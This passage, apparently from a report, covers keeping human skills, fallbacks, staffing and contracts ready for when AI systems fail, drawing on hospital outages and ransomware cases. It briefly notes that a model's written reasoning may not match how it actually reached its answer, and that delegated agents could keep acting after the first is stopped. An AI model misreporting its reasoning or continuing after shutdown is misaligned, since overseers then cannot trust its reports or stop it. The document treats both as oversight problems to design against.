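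Staff can also take their skills to another employer. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that firms in a competitive market would not pay for general training, because a trained worker could leave or demand a higher wage. Singh and colleagues find that this risk still reduces investment in skill when workers care little about what a job teaches them. If workers care a lot, a firm may offer more practice to attract them.

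But the people who get that practice may not be the ones who need it most. A firm that wants only a fallback would give most practice to its least skilled workers and stop when they were good enough to take over. A firm competing for staff might focus it on workers who are already almost as good as the AI, because their extra skill is worth more in the labour market. These results are theoretical and assume that employers mostly pay standard wages, but they suggest that a hospital should check who gets the practice as well as how much there is.

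### Whether liability or insurance would help

Making organisations pay for more of the harm they cause should lead them to maintain more human skill. In Gan and Gan's simulation, doing so more than doubles the share of errors people find when the middle checker fails. But the organisation with the strongest checker already bears all the harm, and its people still find only 21.5% of errors when that checker fails. Liability can correct the incentive to ignore other people's losses, but it does not guarantee that people will meet a minimum standard during a rare failure.

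Bauer describes another way liability might help. A firm whose staff can catch the AI's errors expects to pay damages less often, so it can afford to promise customers more compensation. Customers could then treat a generous promise as evidence of skill they cannot see in the finished work. This works only if customers can prove the firm was at fault, the courts enforce the promise, and the firm has the money to pay.

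Firms do not seem to use contracts this way. Bauer cites a benchmark of 16,140 business-software agreements signed between June 2025 and June 2026. Almost all limited liability to a multiple of the fees, and 96% of those set the limit equal to the fees. Under such a contract, a supplier that charges €100,000 and causes a loss of €2 million pays at most 5% of the loss. When nearly every supplier offers the same terms, customers also cannot tell from the terms which suppliers have kept their skills.

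The arrangement works even less well where a shared fund pays the claims. Bauer's example is the UK's National Health Service, where a hospital gains little financially from keeping its staff in practice if doing so doesn't lower its contribution to the fund. In Bauer's model, liability then provides no information about skill in any of the five occupations, even though injured patients can still claim.

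Insurance has a similar weakness. In *Insuring the Fallback*, Bauer (2026) models an insurer that charges every firm in a profession the same premium. Firms that maintain their skills then subsidise those that do not, which reduces the reward for practice. An insurer could restore part of the reward by inspecting training logs, drill records and staff rosters, and charging well-prepared firms less. In the model's main example, a skilled firm keeps 49% of the financial gain from proving its competence without inspection and 97% with full inspection.

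This is a sensible proposal, particularly because an insurer can see records that a patient or customer never will. But Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, offers a theoretical model without evidence from insured firms. Inspections would also have to include unaided test results, since staff whose training logs show full attendance may still be unable to do the work. Bauer reports that some general liability policies began excluding generative AI in January 2026. Firms with such policies bear more of the risk themselves, which may encourage practice, but a firm that cannot pay a large claim has less reason to worry about it.

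### What the EU AI Act leaves open

Regulators can require a minimum standard directly, as the US nuclear regulator does. For high-risk systems, Articles 14 and 26 of the European Union's AI Act call for effective oversight by people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but do not set such a standard or specify how to keep those people competent.

Gan and Gan point out that the Act also does not specify how an organisation should check that these people could manage without an automated component. The two articles set no requirement like the reactor operators' quarterly shifts, annual test or supervised return. A hospital could therefore train its overseers when it installs an AI system and have no specific duty to check three years later how well they read scans without it.

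These duties do not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Hospitals that already use such systems could test their staff without AI now, while many staff members still remember doing the work themselves. The results would be a baseline that the hospitals cannot recreate later.

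## What should people fall back on when the AI is gone?

People who have kept their skills still need records, tools and a procedure to work with when the AI stops. Many hospital outage plans failed because the outage also disabled things the plans relied on. A fallback should therefore share as little as possible with the system it replaces, including its network, login and supplier.

### Hospital fallbacks and what defeats them

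A read-only copy lets staff look up drug charts and test results but not change them, so the copy and the main record cannot end up with different entries. Severance Hospital in Seoul, which has more than 2,400 beds, regularly copies its records to a backup server. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes how technicians switched the hospital to this server for 90 minutes of planned maintenance, starting at 2 a.m. on a Sunday in August 2023. In that time, 260 people used it to look up records.

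Such a copy works when only the main server is down, because it needs a working network and a server that the failure has not reached. It is useless if ransomware spreads to the backup server or if technicians shut down the whole network. *A Socio-Technical Approach to Preventing, Mitigating, and Recovering from Ransomware Attacks* (Sittig and Singh, 2016) recommends that shutdown in a widespread attack. It also recommends storing backups offline and testing that they can be restored, for example every three months for the most important data and once a year for the rest. Offline backups are harder to attack, but nurses cannot read them until technicians have restored them.

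The intensive care unit at King's College Hospital in London had planned for losing either the server or the network, according to an abstract by Lalmahomed, West and colleagues (2019) for the *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*. If the server failed, staff could open an offline chart on any computer connected to the network. If the network failed as well, they could print charts from designated backup computers, each connected to a printer.

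The unit had to use this plan during an unplanned eight-hour outage. The plan kept the service running, but there were problems. Because the network had failed only in places, it took time to work out whether the network or the server was at fault. The read-only charts became less reliable, and the unit was slow to switch to paper. It also lost track of some important patient information when the day shift handed over to the night shift. Lalmahomed and colleagues think the handover should have prompted an earlier switch. A rule to start printing after a fixed number of minutes might also have helped, because staff could have followed it without knowing what had failed.

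A designated backup computer needs its own recent copy of the charts, backup power and a printer that works without the network. If it runs the same software as the other computers, it can still fail when they do, as one with the faulty CrowdStrike update would have.

Pre-printed forms work during almost any technical failure, but only if staff know how to fill them in. When Jo and colleagues surveyed staff after the maintenance in Seoul, only 11 of the 93 who replied thought they could always write or carry out a paper order without help. Another 74 said they could do it with guidelines, and eight said they could not do it at all. The guidelines therefore need to be on paper too, preferably on the form itself.

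Severance replaced its paper orders with an app it built inside Microsoft Teams, the hospital's messaging service. Doctors entered orders on screens that resembled the usual ones, and the app passed the orders to nurses, the pharmacy and the laboratory. During the maintenance, 282 people opened the app and doctors issued 22 orders, which took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds to complete. Most of the staff who answered the survey found the app helpful.

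This is good evidence that such an app can work during a short planned outage, but 22 orders are a small test for a hospital with 1,936 inpatients. Staff had updated the app's patient list just before the shutdown, which they could not do before an unexpected failure. The app also needs the internet and Microsoft's servers, so it would be unavailable if an attack forced the hospital to disconnect.

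Telephones are an independent fallback only if they do not use the hospital's network. The University of Vermont Medical Center lost its phones, email and patient contact details in October 2020, when its IT department shut down the network to contain an attack. Radiotherapy staff could not call patients to cancel their appointments, so they asked for phone numbers as people arrived. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438* (Siochi, Balter and colleagues, 2025), written for the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, recommends keeping an up-to-date contact list for staff and for everyone with an appointment in the following week. Mobile phones and a printed copy of that list would have solved much of the problem in Vermont.

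### Machines that can run on their own

Some medical equipment still works when the hospital network is down. After ransomware hit a hospital in the Cleveland Clinic system in 2020, radiologists looked at scans on the scanner's own console, saved them to CDs and DVDs, and wrote their reports on paper. Reading scans at the console requires a radiologist in the building, so a hospital that relies on remote specialists at night would need another way to staff the scanner.

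Radiotherapy is harder because the machine needs an exact plan for each patient. It normally gets the plan from a record-and-verify system, which also checks the machine's settings and records each dose. Yale New Haven Health ran this system in a supplier's cloud. When attackers breached the cloud in April 2021, treatment stopped at all six Yale sites, which treated about 260 patients a day. *Are you ready for a cyberattack?* (Pinkham, Sala and colleagues, 2021) reports that the attack had not damaged the hospital's own network, planning software or radiotherapy machines.

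Two days later, staff began treating some patients in file mode, in which the machine loads a plan from a local file. This mode lacked the usual verification, so they made a checklist and paper chart for each patient and repeated all the safety checks. They sent other patients to a nearby hospital that had a machine with a matching beam.

The Provision Center for Proton Therapy, another US clinic, lost its desktop computers, phones and planning system to ransomware on a Monday and Tuesday. Its proton machines ran on Linux behind firewalls and had saved the plans of patients already in treatment. By Friday, the centre was treating 40 patients a day. Staff watched the patients through webcams the staff owned, with cables run under the treatment room doors. The centre's one linear accelerator, a more common type of radiotherapy machine, could not run on its own.

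A machine may also lose safety checks when it runs alone. Provision asked patients to consent to treatment without some of the usual automatic safeguards. Siochi and colleagues consider this consent necessary and say staff should explain the risks of both treating and delaying. They advise against using service mode, which is meant for engineers, unless there is no alternative. Its screens are unfamiliar, and it bypasses many safety features.

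These cases also show why hospitals should check for a standalone mode before they buy a machine. Siochi and colleagues warn that suppliers increasingly require a live connection to the record system, even to log in or give basic treatments. An outage may therefore make such a machine unusable even if the machine itself is working perfectly.

### Five fallbacks for delegated work

An organisation that delegates work to AI can adapt these designs. Suppose a company uses AI to handle refund requests. When the AI stops, some requests are half finished, and staff need to know which customers have already received refunds.

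A running log would show people how far the AI had got with the work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, suggests that an AI agent could report when it starts a task, reaches a checkpoint, runs short of resources and finishes. For a takeover, the log should also show what information the agent used, which of its actions can't be undone, and when the next step is due. Without a log, staff may be able to work out some of this from changes in shared files and databases, though less precisely.

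The log has to be stored somewhere the failure cannot affect. Yale's supplier eventually sent a spreadsheet of each patient's prescribed and delivered doses, which the cloud system had last updated within three minutes of the attack. Until it arrived, staff pieced together the doses from doctors' notes and an internal planning spreadsheet. A copy at the hospital would have been useful from the first day.

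The company should record the AI's actions and inputs separately from its explanations. Tomašev and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer. A transfer recorded in the payment system is much better evidence that a customer received a refund than the AI's statement that it sent one.

Written decision criteria are the equivalent of the paper form. They might tell staff to approve a refund if the customer has a receipt and returned the item within 30 days, and to send anything else to a supervisor. If the criteria existed only in the AI's instructions or in patterns it had learned, staff would have to invent new ones during the outage. People should write the criteria themselves, because criteria copied from the AI's past decisions could preserve the fault that led the company to switch it off. They should also test the criteria on old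 cases without the model.

A simpler mode uses ordinary software with fixed rules for the easiest cases and leaves the rest to people. Vermont's radiotherapy department did something similar during the outage, treating a few patients with simple rectangular beams because staff could type in the settings and easily check them. Its physicists wrote software during the outage to deliver more complex treatments, but kept it as a last resort for safety reasons and never used it. A company should therefore build and test its simpler mode in advance.

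A second model from another supplier could take over more of the work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest agreements that name a backup agent and automatically give it the task if the first agent misses a deadline. But a substitute may respond differently to the same instructions, so the company needs to test it on its own cases. This can take days if the substitute is not ready. After an attack in March 2021, a small radiotherapy department needed several days of testing before it could use a temporary planning system, even though it had an offline backup of its machine's data and a nearby hospital with matching data to compare against.

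A second supplier is no help if it depends on the same data centre or network as the first, and help from a neighbouring organisation can carry a similar risk. Scantlebury and colleagues describe an English hospital that lost its electronic pathology system in 2016. A neighbouring hospital provided its pathology service, so a single failure disrupted both.

The last option is to pause the service. This needs no software, but the organisation must be able to tell customers and know how long each kind of work can wait. Sittig and Singh suggest sorting systems into those a hospital cannot do without and those it could lose for an hour, a day or a week. The same categories would work for delegated tasks. Pausing can be harmful even when nobody is in immediate danger. For example, long interruptions to radiotherapy can make treatment less effective.

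The table shows when each fallback would still work.

| Fallback | AI supplier has an outage | Organisation's own network is down | People no longer trust the AI's output | AI is permanently withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running log | Yes, if there is a copy outside the supplier's system | Only with a recent offline or printed copy | Yes for actions, but staff must check the conclusions | Yes, for unfinished tasks |
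| Written criteria | Yes | Yes, on paper | Yes, if people wrote them independently | Yes, if staff stay in practice |
| Simpler rule-based mode | Yes, if it runs elsewhere | Only on a separate computer | Yes, unless it uses the AI's output | Yes, for simple cases |
| Second supplier's model | Yes, if the suppliers are independent | Only with a separate connection | Perhaps, but it may have the same fault | Yes, unless the same order or dispute affects it |
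| Pausing the service | Yes | Yes, if staff can reach customers | Yes, but old errors remain | Only until the work becomes urgent |

No single fallback is enough. The log and the written criteria are cheap and make the other fallbacks more useful, so it makes sense to start with them. A second model is the most convenient replacement during an ordinary supplier outage, but an organisation that relies on it alone has no fallback when its own network is down.

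### Who may switch the AI off?

An organisation can decide who will stop the AI, and on what grounds, before the AI fails silently. In *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review of clinical AI, Haimovich and Fazel (2026) recommend that a hospital name an accountable clinical owner for each system and agree in advance on what would make it suspend the system. They suggest three triggers: a serious error caused by the system, an error rate above a set limit, and a product update that the hospital has not validated. They acknowledge that the evidence they reviewed does not show whether such measures reduce harm.

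A lower error limit catches more failures but causes more false alarms. Suppose hospital staff check 100 AI-written notes a week, and about 1% normally leave out something important. If the hospital suspends the AI whenever staff find three or more such notes, it will suspend a normally working system about one week in 13. If the true error rate rises to 5%, the rule has an 88% chance of catching the problem in the first week. Lowering the limit to two raises that chance to 96%, but false alarms then occur about one week in four. Each false alarm also uses staff time, so a hospital with a weak fallback may be tempted to set the limit too high.

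The owner will not always be on duty, so each shift needs someone who can stop the AI without asking the supplier or waiting for a committee. Sittig and Singh's advice on ransomware is that anyone who sees a ransom message should turn off their own computer and report it, while the IT department decides whether to shut down the network. The same division of authority would suit AI. Any nurse could stop using it for one patient, while the person in charge of the shift could stop it for everyone.

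For AI agents that act on their own, Tomašev and colleagues propose that the response to a failure should depend on whether anyone can undo the action. If an agent fails at a reversible task, such as drafting an email, the system can automatically give the task to another agent. If it fails at an important task that nobody can reverse, the system should stop it immediately or call a person. An agent may also have passed parts of its task to other agents, which could continue after it stops, so the proposal includes circuit breakers that cancel access permissions along the whole chain. The researchers have not tested this design in a working organisation, but anyone who builds an off switch will have to deal with agents that continue after the first one stops.

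Staff then need to know that the AI is off. A message inside the AI tool will not reach people who have stopped looking at it, and an email may not arrive during a network failure. Phone alerts and loudspeakers are better if they do not depend on the same network. The message should name the fallback and the person in charge. After a silent failure, it should also give the time from which staff should distrust the AI's output. Technicians should also block access to the AI so that one ward does not keep using it while another works by hand.

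### Contracts and exit plans

A good contract can give an organisation time to replace an AI supplier. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has rules on this for banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies (EUR-Lex, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*), and has applied since 17 January 2025 (PwC Legal, 2026). DORA covers computing services in general. In *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), a note to AI suppliers, the law firm Goodwin expects DORA's requirements to keep shaping the contracts that financial customers ask suppliers to sign.

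Suppose a bank wants to buy an AI service that screens payments for fraud. Under the text of DORA on EUR-Lex, it must first assess whether the service supports a critical or important function, which fraud screening probably does. It must then consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace, and whether the bank already relies on that supplier, or a closely connected one, for other important services. If the supplier may use subcontractors, the bank must also weigh the risks of subcontracting. A bank that does this properly should find out whether its main AI service and its backup use the same cloud company.

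The contract must let the bank leave in situations such as a serious breach by the supplier, evidence of weak risk management, or changes that could affect how well the service works. The supplier must return the bank's data in an accessible format if the contract ends or the supplier goes out of business. It must also help during an incident, free or at a price agreed in advance.

For critical or important functions, the bank must document an exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The plan must allow the bank to move the work to another supplier or bring it back in-house without disrupting its business or lowering the quality of service to its customers. It must cover a decline in service quality as well as a complete failure. The contract must also include an "adequate" transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service.

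These rules are useful, and a hospital could copy most of them into its own contracts. But a transition period helps only if the supplier is able and allowed to continue the service. It would not have prevented Anthropic's overnight withdrawal of two models in June 2026. DORA also requires contingency measures to keep the business running, which matter more than the exit plan when a service is withdrawn suddenly.

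The articles on suppliers and exit plans also do not set a standard for the skills of a bank's staff. A bank could test its exit plan by moving its data to another supplier without finding out whether its staff can recognise a fraudulent payment. If the plan is to bring the work back in-house, a meaningful test would have to include people doing the work.

DORA also gives EU authorities some power over suppliers. On 18 November 2025, they published a list of 19 critical technology suppliers, according to Banco de España's *Supervision of critical ICT third-party providers*. Overseers can inspect these companies and recommend changes to terms that might create a single point of failure. If a supplier refuses to provide information or reports, or to allow an inspection, they can impose daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. These penalties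 do not apply to rejecting a recommendation. The European Supervisory Authorities' *ESA Statement on frontier AI models*, issued in July 2026, concentrates on the danger that attackers will use AI to exploit weaknesses in shared infrastructure, so it is of limited help to a bank planning for the loss of its AI supplier.

Hospitals need more specific terms for equipment. Siochi and colleagues recommend that cloud suppliers offer a local fallback and that machines have an emergency account that works without the network. They mark which of their recommendations US law or regulatory guidance already covers, and neither of these is marked, so a hospital that wants them may have to negotiate before it buys. Haimovich and Fazel likewise advise settling liability, insurance and incident reporting before a hospital starts using an AI system.

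### Giving the work back to the machine

Once the system returns, staff have to reconcile its records with the work done during the outage. At Severance, the app emailed each doctor the details of their orders, and the doctors re-entered them into the main system. At King's, transferring prescriptions after only eight hours was slow and prone to error, and took up the time of the team responsible for the computer system. The hospital in the Cleveland Clinic's network had to manually send the scans from the outage to its image archive, and radiologists had to dictate their reports again.

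Reconciliation can also uncover mistakes made during the takeover. In Vermont, staff had talked to patients and checked their printed calendars to work out how many radiotherapy sessions each had received. When technicians restored the old system about three months later, it showed that three patients had received one session too many or too few. Pinkham and colleagues attribute these errors to data lost at the time of the attack. A regularly printed list of completed sessions might have prevented them.

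Yale built a new local server, which was ready for all its machines after 20 days, and used it for new patients. Most patients already being treated in file mode finished their course that way. Running two systems side by side carries risks, but staff were exhausted and would have had to re-enter every unfinished treatment record to move everyone to the new server. The last file-mode treatment took place 57 days after the cloud failed.

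The same approach could work for AI. People would finish the cases they had started, and the AI would receive only new ones. This would work better for refund requests that take a day or two than for insurance claims that take a year. For long cases, staff would have to transfer the work at an agreed point and record every decision they had made.

After an outage, an AI system also needs checks that a record system may not. It may still have tasks queued from before the outage and could pay a refund that an employee has already paid. Staff should compare the queue with the log and cancel anything they have completed. They should also label each decision made during the outage as coming from a person, the simpler mode or a second model, so that they can trace later errors to their source.

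The organisation should test the AI again before it resumes work, especially if the supplier has changed the model. Siochi and colleagues recommend testing radiotherapy systems from end to end after switching to a backup or replacement. For new clinical AI, Haimovich and Fazel recommend shadow mode, in which the system produces recommendations that do not affect care. An organisation could also use shadow mode after an outage to compare the AI's answers with those of the staff still doing the work.

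How long reconciliation takes depends largely on how staff recorded their work. Suppose they handled 100 cases a day by hand for ten days, and each takes six minutes to enter and check. That is 100 hours of work on top of their normal duties. If they had used a spreadsheet with the same fields as the main system, technicians might be able to upload it, and staff would only have to check the entries. Siochi and colleagues ask suppliers to build a similar feature into radiotherapy machines, so that they store treatment records locally during an attack and upload them when the record system returns.

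## How many people and how much spare capacity are needed?

A team that has switched to its fallback usually takes longer over each case. The organisation then has to find more people or delay some of the work, and hospitals have often had to do both.

### A four-day outage in Sweden

In November 2017, a Swedish county of 457,000 people updated the electronic records system at its three emergency hospitals. Staff had known for more than a month to expect 44 hours of downtime, but the new version needed more server capacity than the county had, and the downtime lasted 96 hours. Clinical staff had asked for a full-scale test beforehand but were turned down for lack of resources.

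Researchers happened to be measuring workload in the emergency departments that month. Staff rated it five times a day on a scale from 1 to 6, and the researchers counted 4 or more as high. The table shows the results from *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* (Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms, 2019). Figures before the arrow are from normal operation, and figures after it are from downtime.

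| | Linköping (university hospital) | Norrköping (community hospital) | Motala (rural hospital) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of high workload | 28.5% → 38.4% | Not measured | 22.9% → 41.0% |
| Median stay | 3 h 56 min → 4 h 15 min | 3 h 34 min → 4 h 50 min | 2 h 47 min → 2 h 51 min |
| Patients per bed | 0.42 → 0.48 | 0.71 → 1.59 | 0.45 → 0.47 |
| Extra staff | A doctor, a nurse and an enrolled nurse | One junior doctor in the daytime | One doctor in the daytime, only for triage |
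| Substitute for the electronic patient list | Shared digital list | None | Whiteboard |

No more patients arrived than usual, so the extra load came from how staff had to work. Staff at Norrköping were too busy to collect workload ratings, so the study probably misses the heaviest workload of the three.

The number of patients in a department equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by their average stay. Norrköping had more than twice as many patients per bed with no more arrivals, so the average stay must have more than doubled. The median stay rose by only about a third, so either a minority of patients stayed a very long time, or staff working on paper recorded some departures late.

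Wretborn and colleagues suspect that extra staff and a substitute patient list limited the crowding at the other two hospitals. That is plausible, but three hospitals are too few to separate the two effects, and Motala's department is small enough for staff to see everyone in it. Patients at Motala stayed hardly any longer than usual, yet Motala had the largest rise in high workload ratings. Its staff seem to have kept patients moving partly by working harder.

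People can do that for four days, but not for months. For *A resilient workforce* (2023), Moore, Khurshid and colleagues interviewed 36 Irish health workers in groups, four to five months after the 2021 cyberattack on the national health service. One described working days of 16 hours or more, and another said that sick leave had "gone through the roof". Participants found the attack more stressful than the whole COVID-19 pandemic up to then. One service still estimated its digital productivity at 30% below normal. The participants came from the services the attack had hit hardest, so their experience may not be typical. Still, an organisation that relies on overtime in the first week should expect to have fewer staff available later.

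### Rationing chemotherapy in Vermont

Staff at the University of Vermont's cancer service could not keep it running at its usual rate, even by working harder, after a cyberattack in October 2020 cut off its electronic records for 25 days. Doctors lost the templates that set out each patient's drugs and doses, and nurses and pharmacists lost the automatic checks. The backup computer system also failed in the infusion unit, where outpatients receive chemotherapy.

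*Cancer Care in the Wake of a Cyberattack*, by Ades, Adrianzen Herrera and colleagues, reports that outpatient visits averaged 41% below their level in the previous two months, and new-patient visits 39% below. Infusion visits fell by 63% in the first week (the paper's abstract gives 52%).

The unit first treated patients whose drugs were easy to verify, such as those on fixed doses. Doctors wrote each order 24 hours ahead so that nurses and pharmacists could check it by hand. Once managers knew that the outage would last weeks, they set up a command centre that gave each doctor a list of patients with missed or upcoming treatment. The doctors sorted them into three tiers:

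- Tier 1 patients needed treatment now because it might cure them, was urgent, relieved severe symptoms or had a proven effect on survival.
- Tier 2 patients could safely wait one or two weeks.
- Tier 3 patients could wait at least two weeks, for example because they had been stable for a long time on maintenance treatment.

The command centre included managers, nurses, a pharmacy manager and an ethics consultant. Ades and colleagues advise hospitals to have a committee, rather than a single clinician, make rationing decisions, and to offer a way to appeal them. They also rule out sex, race, disability, wealth and profession as criteria.

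The service added capacity at the same time. It hired travelling nurses, found doctors to cover extra shifts, opened the infusion unit in the evenings and at weekends, and sent some patients to affiliated hospitals. It generally stopped accepting new patients at the outpatient clinic. People with urgent conditions such as acute leukaemia were admitted directly to hospital, and those who needed standard treatment went to other sites.

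Extra people help only if they can do the part of the work that is holding up the rest. Infusion visits gradually recovered, but more nurses could not solve every problem. The hospital suspended all outpatient scans for the duration, so some new patients had to travel for scans and biopsies it would normally have done itself.

Managers can miss this if they look only at the total number of people. Gan and Gan give an example from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, where submissions rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025 and the number of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, rose by only 31.9%, so the average number of papers per chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1.

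Postponing treatment also carries risks. Doherty (2021) reports in *The Multifaceted Threat of Cyberattacks in Oncology* that a large meta-analysis found each four-week delay to cancer surgery was associated with a 6 to 8% higher risk of death. For drug treatment before or after surgery, the increase ranged from 1 to 28%. Vermont's records were down for almost four weeks. Ades and colleagues do not report how the postponed patients fared, so "safe to delay" was the doctors' judgement, not a measured result.

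### A worked example

In this invented example, a team uses AI to process 600 cases a day, seven days a week, and a person spends two minutes reviewing each result. When the AI stops, each case takes 12 minutes by hand. Everyone works an eight-hour day.

| | Cases a day | Minutes per case | Hours of work | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the AI's results | 600 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Doing everything by hand | 600 | 12 | 120 | 15 |
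| Doing only urgent cases by hand | 240 | 12 | 48 | 6 |

The usual three people can do only 120 of the day's 600 cases by hand. If 60% of the cases can wait, 240 are still urgent, and the team needs six people to do them. In this example, sorting the cases reduces the shortage from 12 people to three, far more than working faster is likely to.

The other 360 cases a day pile up, so 5,040 are waiting after 14 days. When the AI is back in use, three people have four hours a day left between them after reviewing the new cases. That is enough for 120 old cases a day, so clearing the backlog takes 42 days. Six people have 28 spare hours a day and clear it in six days. Adding just a fourth person would cut the time to 14 days.

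These figures assume that staff trust the AI as much as they did before. If they spend 2.4 minutes on each result instead of two, the new cases alone fill the 24 hours that three people can work, and the backlog never shrinks.

The example also depends on how long the postponed cases can wait. Suppose the limit is 14 days and the AI is still down on day 15. The 360 cases postponed on the first day are now due, along with 240 new urgent ones, and the same happens every day after that, so the team needs all 15 people. Postponing cases gives an organisation 14 days to find enough people, and it should start looking well before the 14 days are up.

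*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) proves that when a system divides work between AI and people, and the work that has to go to people arrives faster, on average, than they can do it, the queue eventually grows past any limit. A better way of assigning cases cannot prevent this, so the organisation has to add staff or turn work away.

### Why delays grow sharply near full use

Six people with 48 working hours between them are not enough for 48 hours of urgent work, because cases arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. When few cases come in, staff have idle time that they cannot save for the next rush. A team with no spare capacity therefore falls behind in every busy period and cannot catch up.

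Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the size of the effect. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula to teams that work with AI:

average wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) ÷ 2 × time per case

- ρ is the share of the team's time that the work takes up.
- c measures how much the time per case varies. It is the standard deviation divided by the average.
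- The time per case is for the whole team working as one, so eight people who each need 12 minutes finish a case every 1.5 minutes.

The first part of the formula rises slowly and then very fast as staff get busier. It is 1 when staff are busy 50% of the time, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%, and it grows without limit as they approach 100%. The table applies the formula to the 240 urgent cases, with c set to 1.

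| People | Share of time in use | ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) | Average wait before work starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | No limit | Keeps growing |
| 7 | 86% | 6 | 10 minutes |
| 8 | 75% | 3 | 4.5 minutes |
| 10 | 60% | 1.5 | 1.8 minutes |

A seventh person makes the wait manageable, and each additional person helps less. But if one of the seven falls ill, the team is back at 100% of capacity. Eight is safer, especially as nobody works for all 480 minutes of a shift. Waits also get longer if the time per case varies more. If most cases take a few minutes and a few take hours, so that c is 3, the average wait with seven people rises from 10 minutes to about 51.

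Small teams need proportionally more spare capacity. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) traces a common staffing rule to work by Halfin and Whitt in 1981. In its usual form, a team needs R people for the work plus a margin of about √R. If the work needs 6 people, the margin is 2.4 people, or 41%. If it needs 60, the margin is 7.7 people, or 13%. Ten small clinics that each keep their own reserve therefore need many more spare people than one large hospital with the same total workload.

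Bartolucci and Vivo also find that, in their model, a reviewer under pressure lets more AI results through unchecked, because time spent on one result delays every other case in the queue. Managers with a 5,040-case backlog should expect the temptation to skip checks just after the AI returns, when careful checking matters most.

A team can use the same model to decide whether a substitute AI would reduce its workload. Suppose each of the AI's results takes two minutes to review, but one in five contains an error that reviewers miss and that later takes an hour to correct. The average case then takes 14 minutes of human time, two more than doing it by hand. The model is theoretical, and a team would have to measure its own review and correction times to use it.

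### Where extra people can come from

If a job normally needs three people but would need eight when taken back from AI, an organisation that doesn't keep all eight has to find the rest elsewhere. Nobody appears to have directly compared the main sources of extra staff, so the timings below are rough judgements.

| Source | How soon it helps | Cost | What could remove it at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
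| Cross-trained staff from other departments | Same shift | Regular practice, and less work done in their own department | Their own department loses its systems too |
| People who left recently | Days | Keeping in touch, refreshers and perhaps a retainer | New jobs, or skills that have faded |
| Agency workers | Days to weeks | Little beforehand, high fees during the outage | Other organisations hit by the same failure hire them first |
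| Mutual aid from a similar organisation | Hours, if both have agreed in advance | Joint planning, and repaying the help | The partner uses the same system or supplier |
| Deferring or refusing work | At once | Little for the organisation, possibly a lot for the people who wait | Postponed work becomes urgent |

Cross-trained staff are the best choice for the first day because they are already in the building and know the organisation. But they have to train before the outage. During the pandemic, British hospitals moved surgical staff to intensive care and COVID-19 wards, often without the skills they needed. Formal training existed, but there was not always time for it, according to *UK Healthcare Workers’ Experiences of Major System Change in Elective Surgery*.

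Runners need very little training, and hospitals hit by cyberattacks have used non-clinical staff for the job, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Study Identifies Lack of Preparedness for Ransomware Attacks in Emergency Departments*. An outage may also free some people. Staff in Irish residential homes told Moore and colleagues that they had more time to talk to residents while the computers were off. A manager who knows which departments become quieter during an outage can plan to borrow staff from them.

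People who left recently may be more useful as teachers than as extra workers. Many Irish staff had never recorded anything on paper, so more experienced colleagues had to train them. Those colleagues were current employees, though, and no study seems to have tested how well former employees do when they are called back. Even so, a retired specialist who can show ten people how to do a case by hand is likely to contribute more than one who does 40 cases a day. The supply of such people will shrink, because five years after an organisation hands a job to AI, its most recent leavers may never have done the job by hand either.

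Agency workers helped in Vermont, where the outage lasted long enough for them to arrive. They are less useful for a two-day failure, and they need someone to explain the local forms.

### The limits of mutual aid

Mutual aid works best when the partner is close, has room and uses different systems. Many hospitals do not have such a partner.

*A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* reports that the 2021 attack in Ireland stopped treatment at all five public radiotherapy departments and interrupted the care of 513 patients. All five were down, so they could not take each other's patients. Private centres were unaffected, and the health service paid some of them to treat the most urgent cases.

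American hospital groups have the same weakness. Van Alstin's *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022* reports the Health Management Academy's count of attacks up to September 2026. Twenty-one of the 65 attacks hit at least two hospitals at once, and the largest took records offline at about 140. The count includes only disruptions that became public, but in about a third of those cases, a hospital that relied on its sister hospitals might have found that they were working on paper too.

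Distance is the main obstacle in rural areas. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* (2024), which covered 43 rural and 117 urban hospitals, found that the nearest working hospital was four to seven times farther from an attacked one in rural areas than in cities. The median journey was more than 30 minutes for rural hospitals and less than 10 for urban ones, according to *Rural hospitals may be more vulnerable to ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2024). In Louisiana alone, 30 hospitals are at least a 20-minute drive from the next one, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank.

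In the first week of an attack, emergency visits fell by 10.0% at rural hospitals and 19.3% at urban ones. The difference may be partly chance, but it is consistent with rural patients having nowhere else to go. Outpatient visits, which can often wait, fell by 35.3% at rural hospitals and 22.0% at urban ones. A rural hospital may therefore be able to postpone a lot of routine work and still have most of its emergencies to treat.

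A rural hospital also has fewer people to treat its patients. NIHCM's *How Do Ransomware Attacks Impact Rural Hospitals?* reports that the attacked rural hospitals had fewer beds and were less likely to belong to a larger group. Small teams need proportionally more spare capacity. When attackers hit the hospital in Falls City, Nebraska, it kept its emergency room open but sent critical patients elsewhere, DysruptionHub reports. This keeps the hospital's workload manageable, but it means a longer journey for the patients least able to tolerate it.

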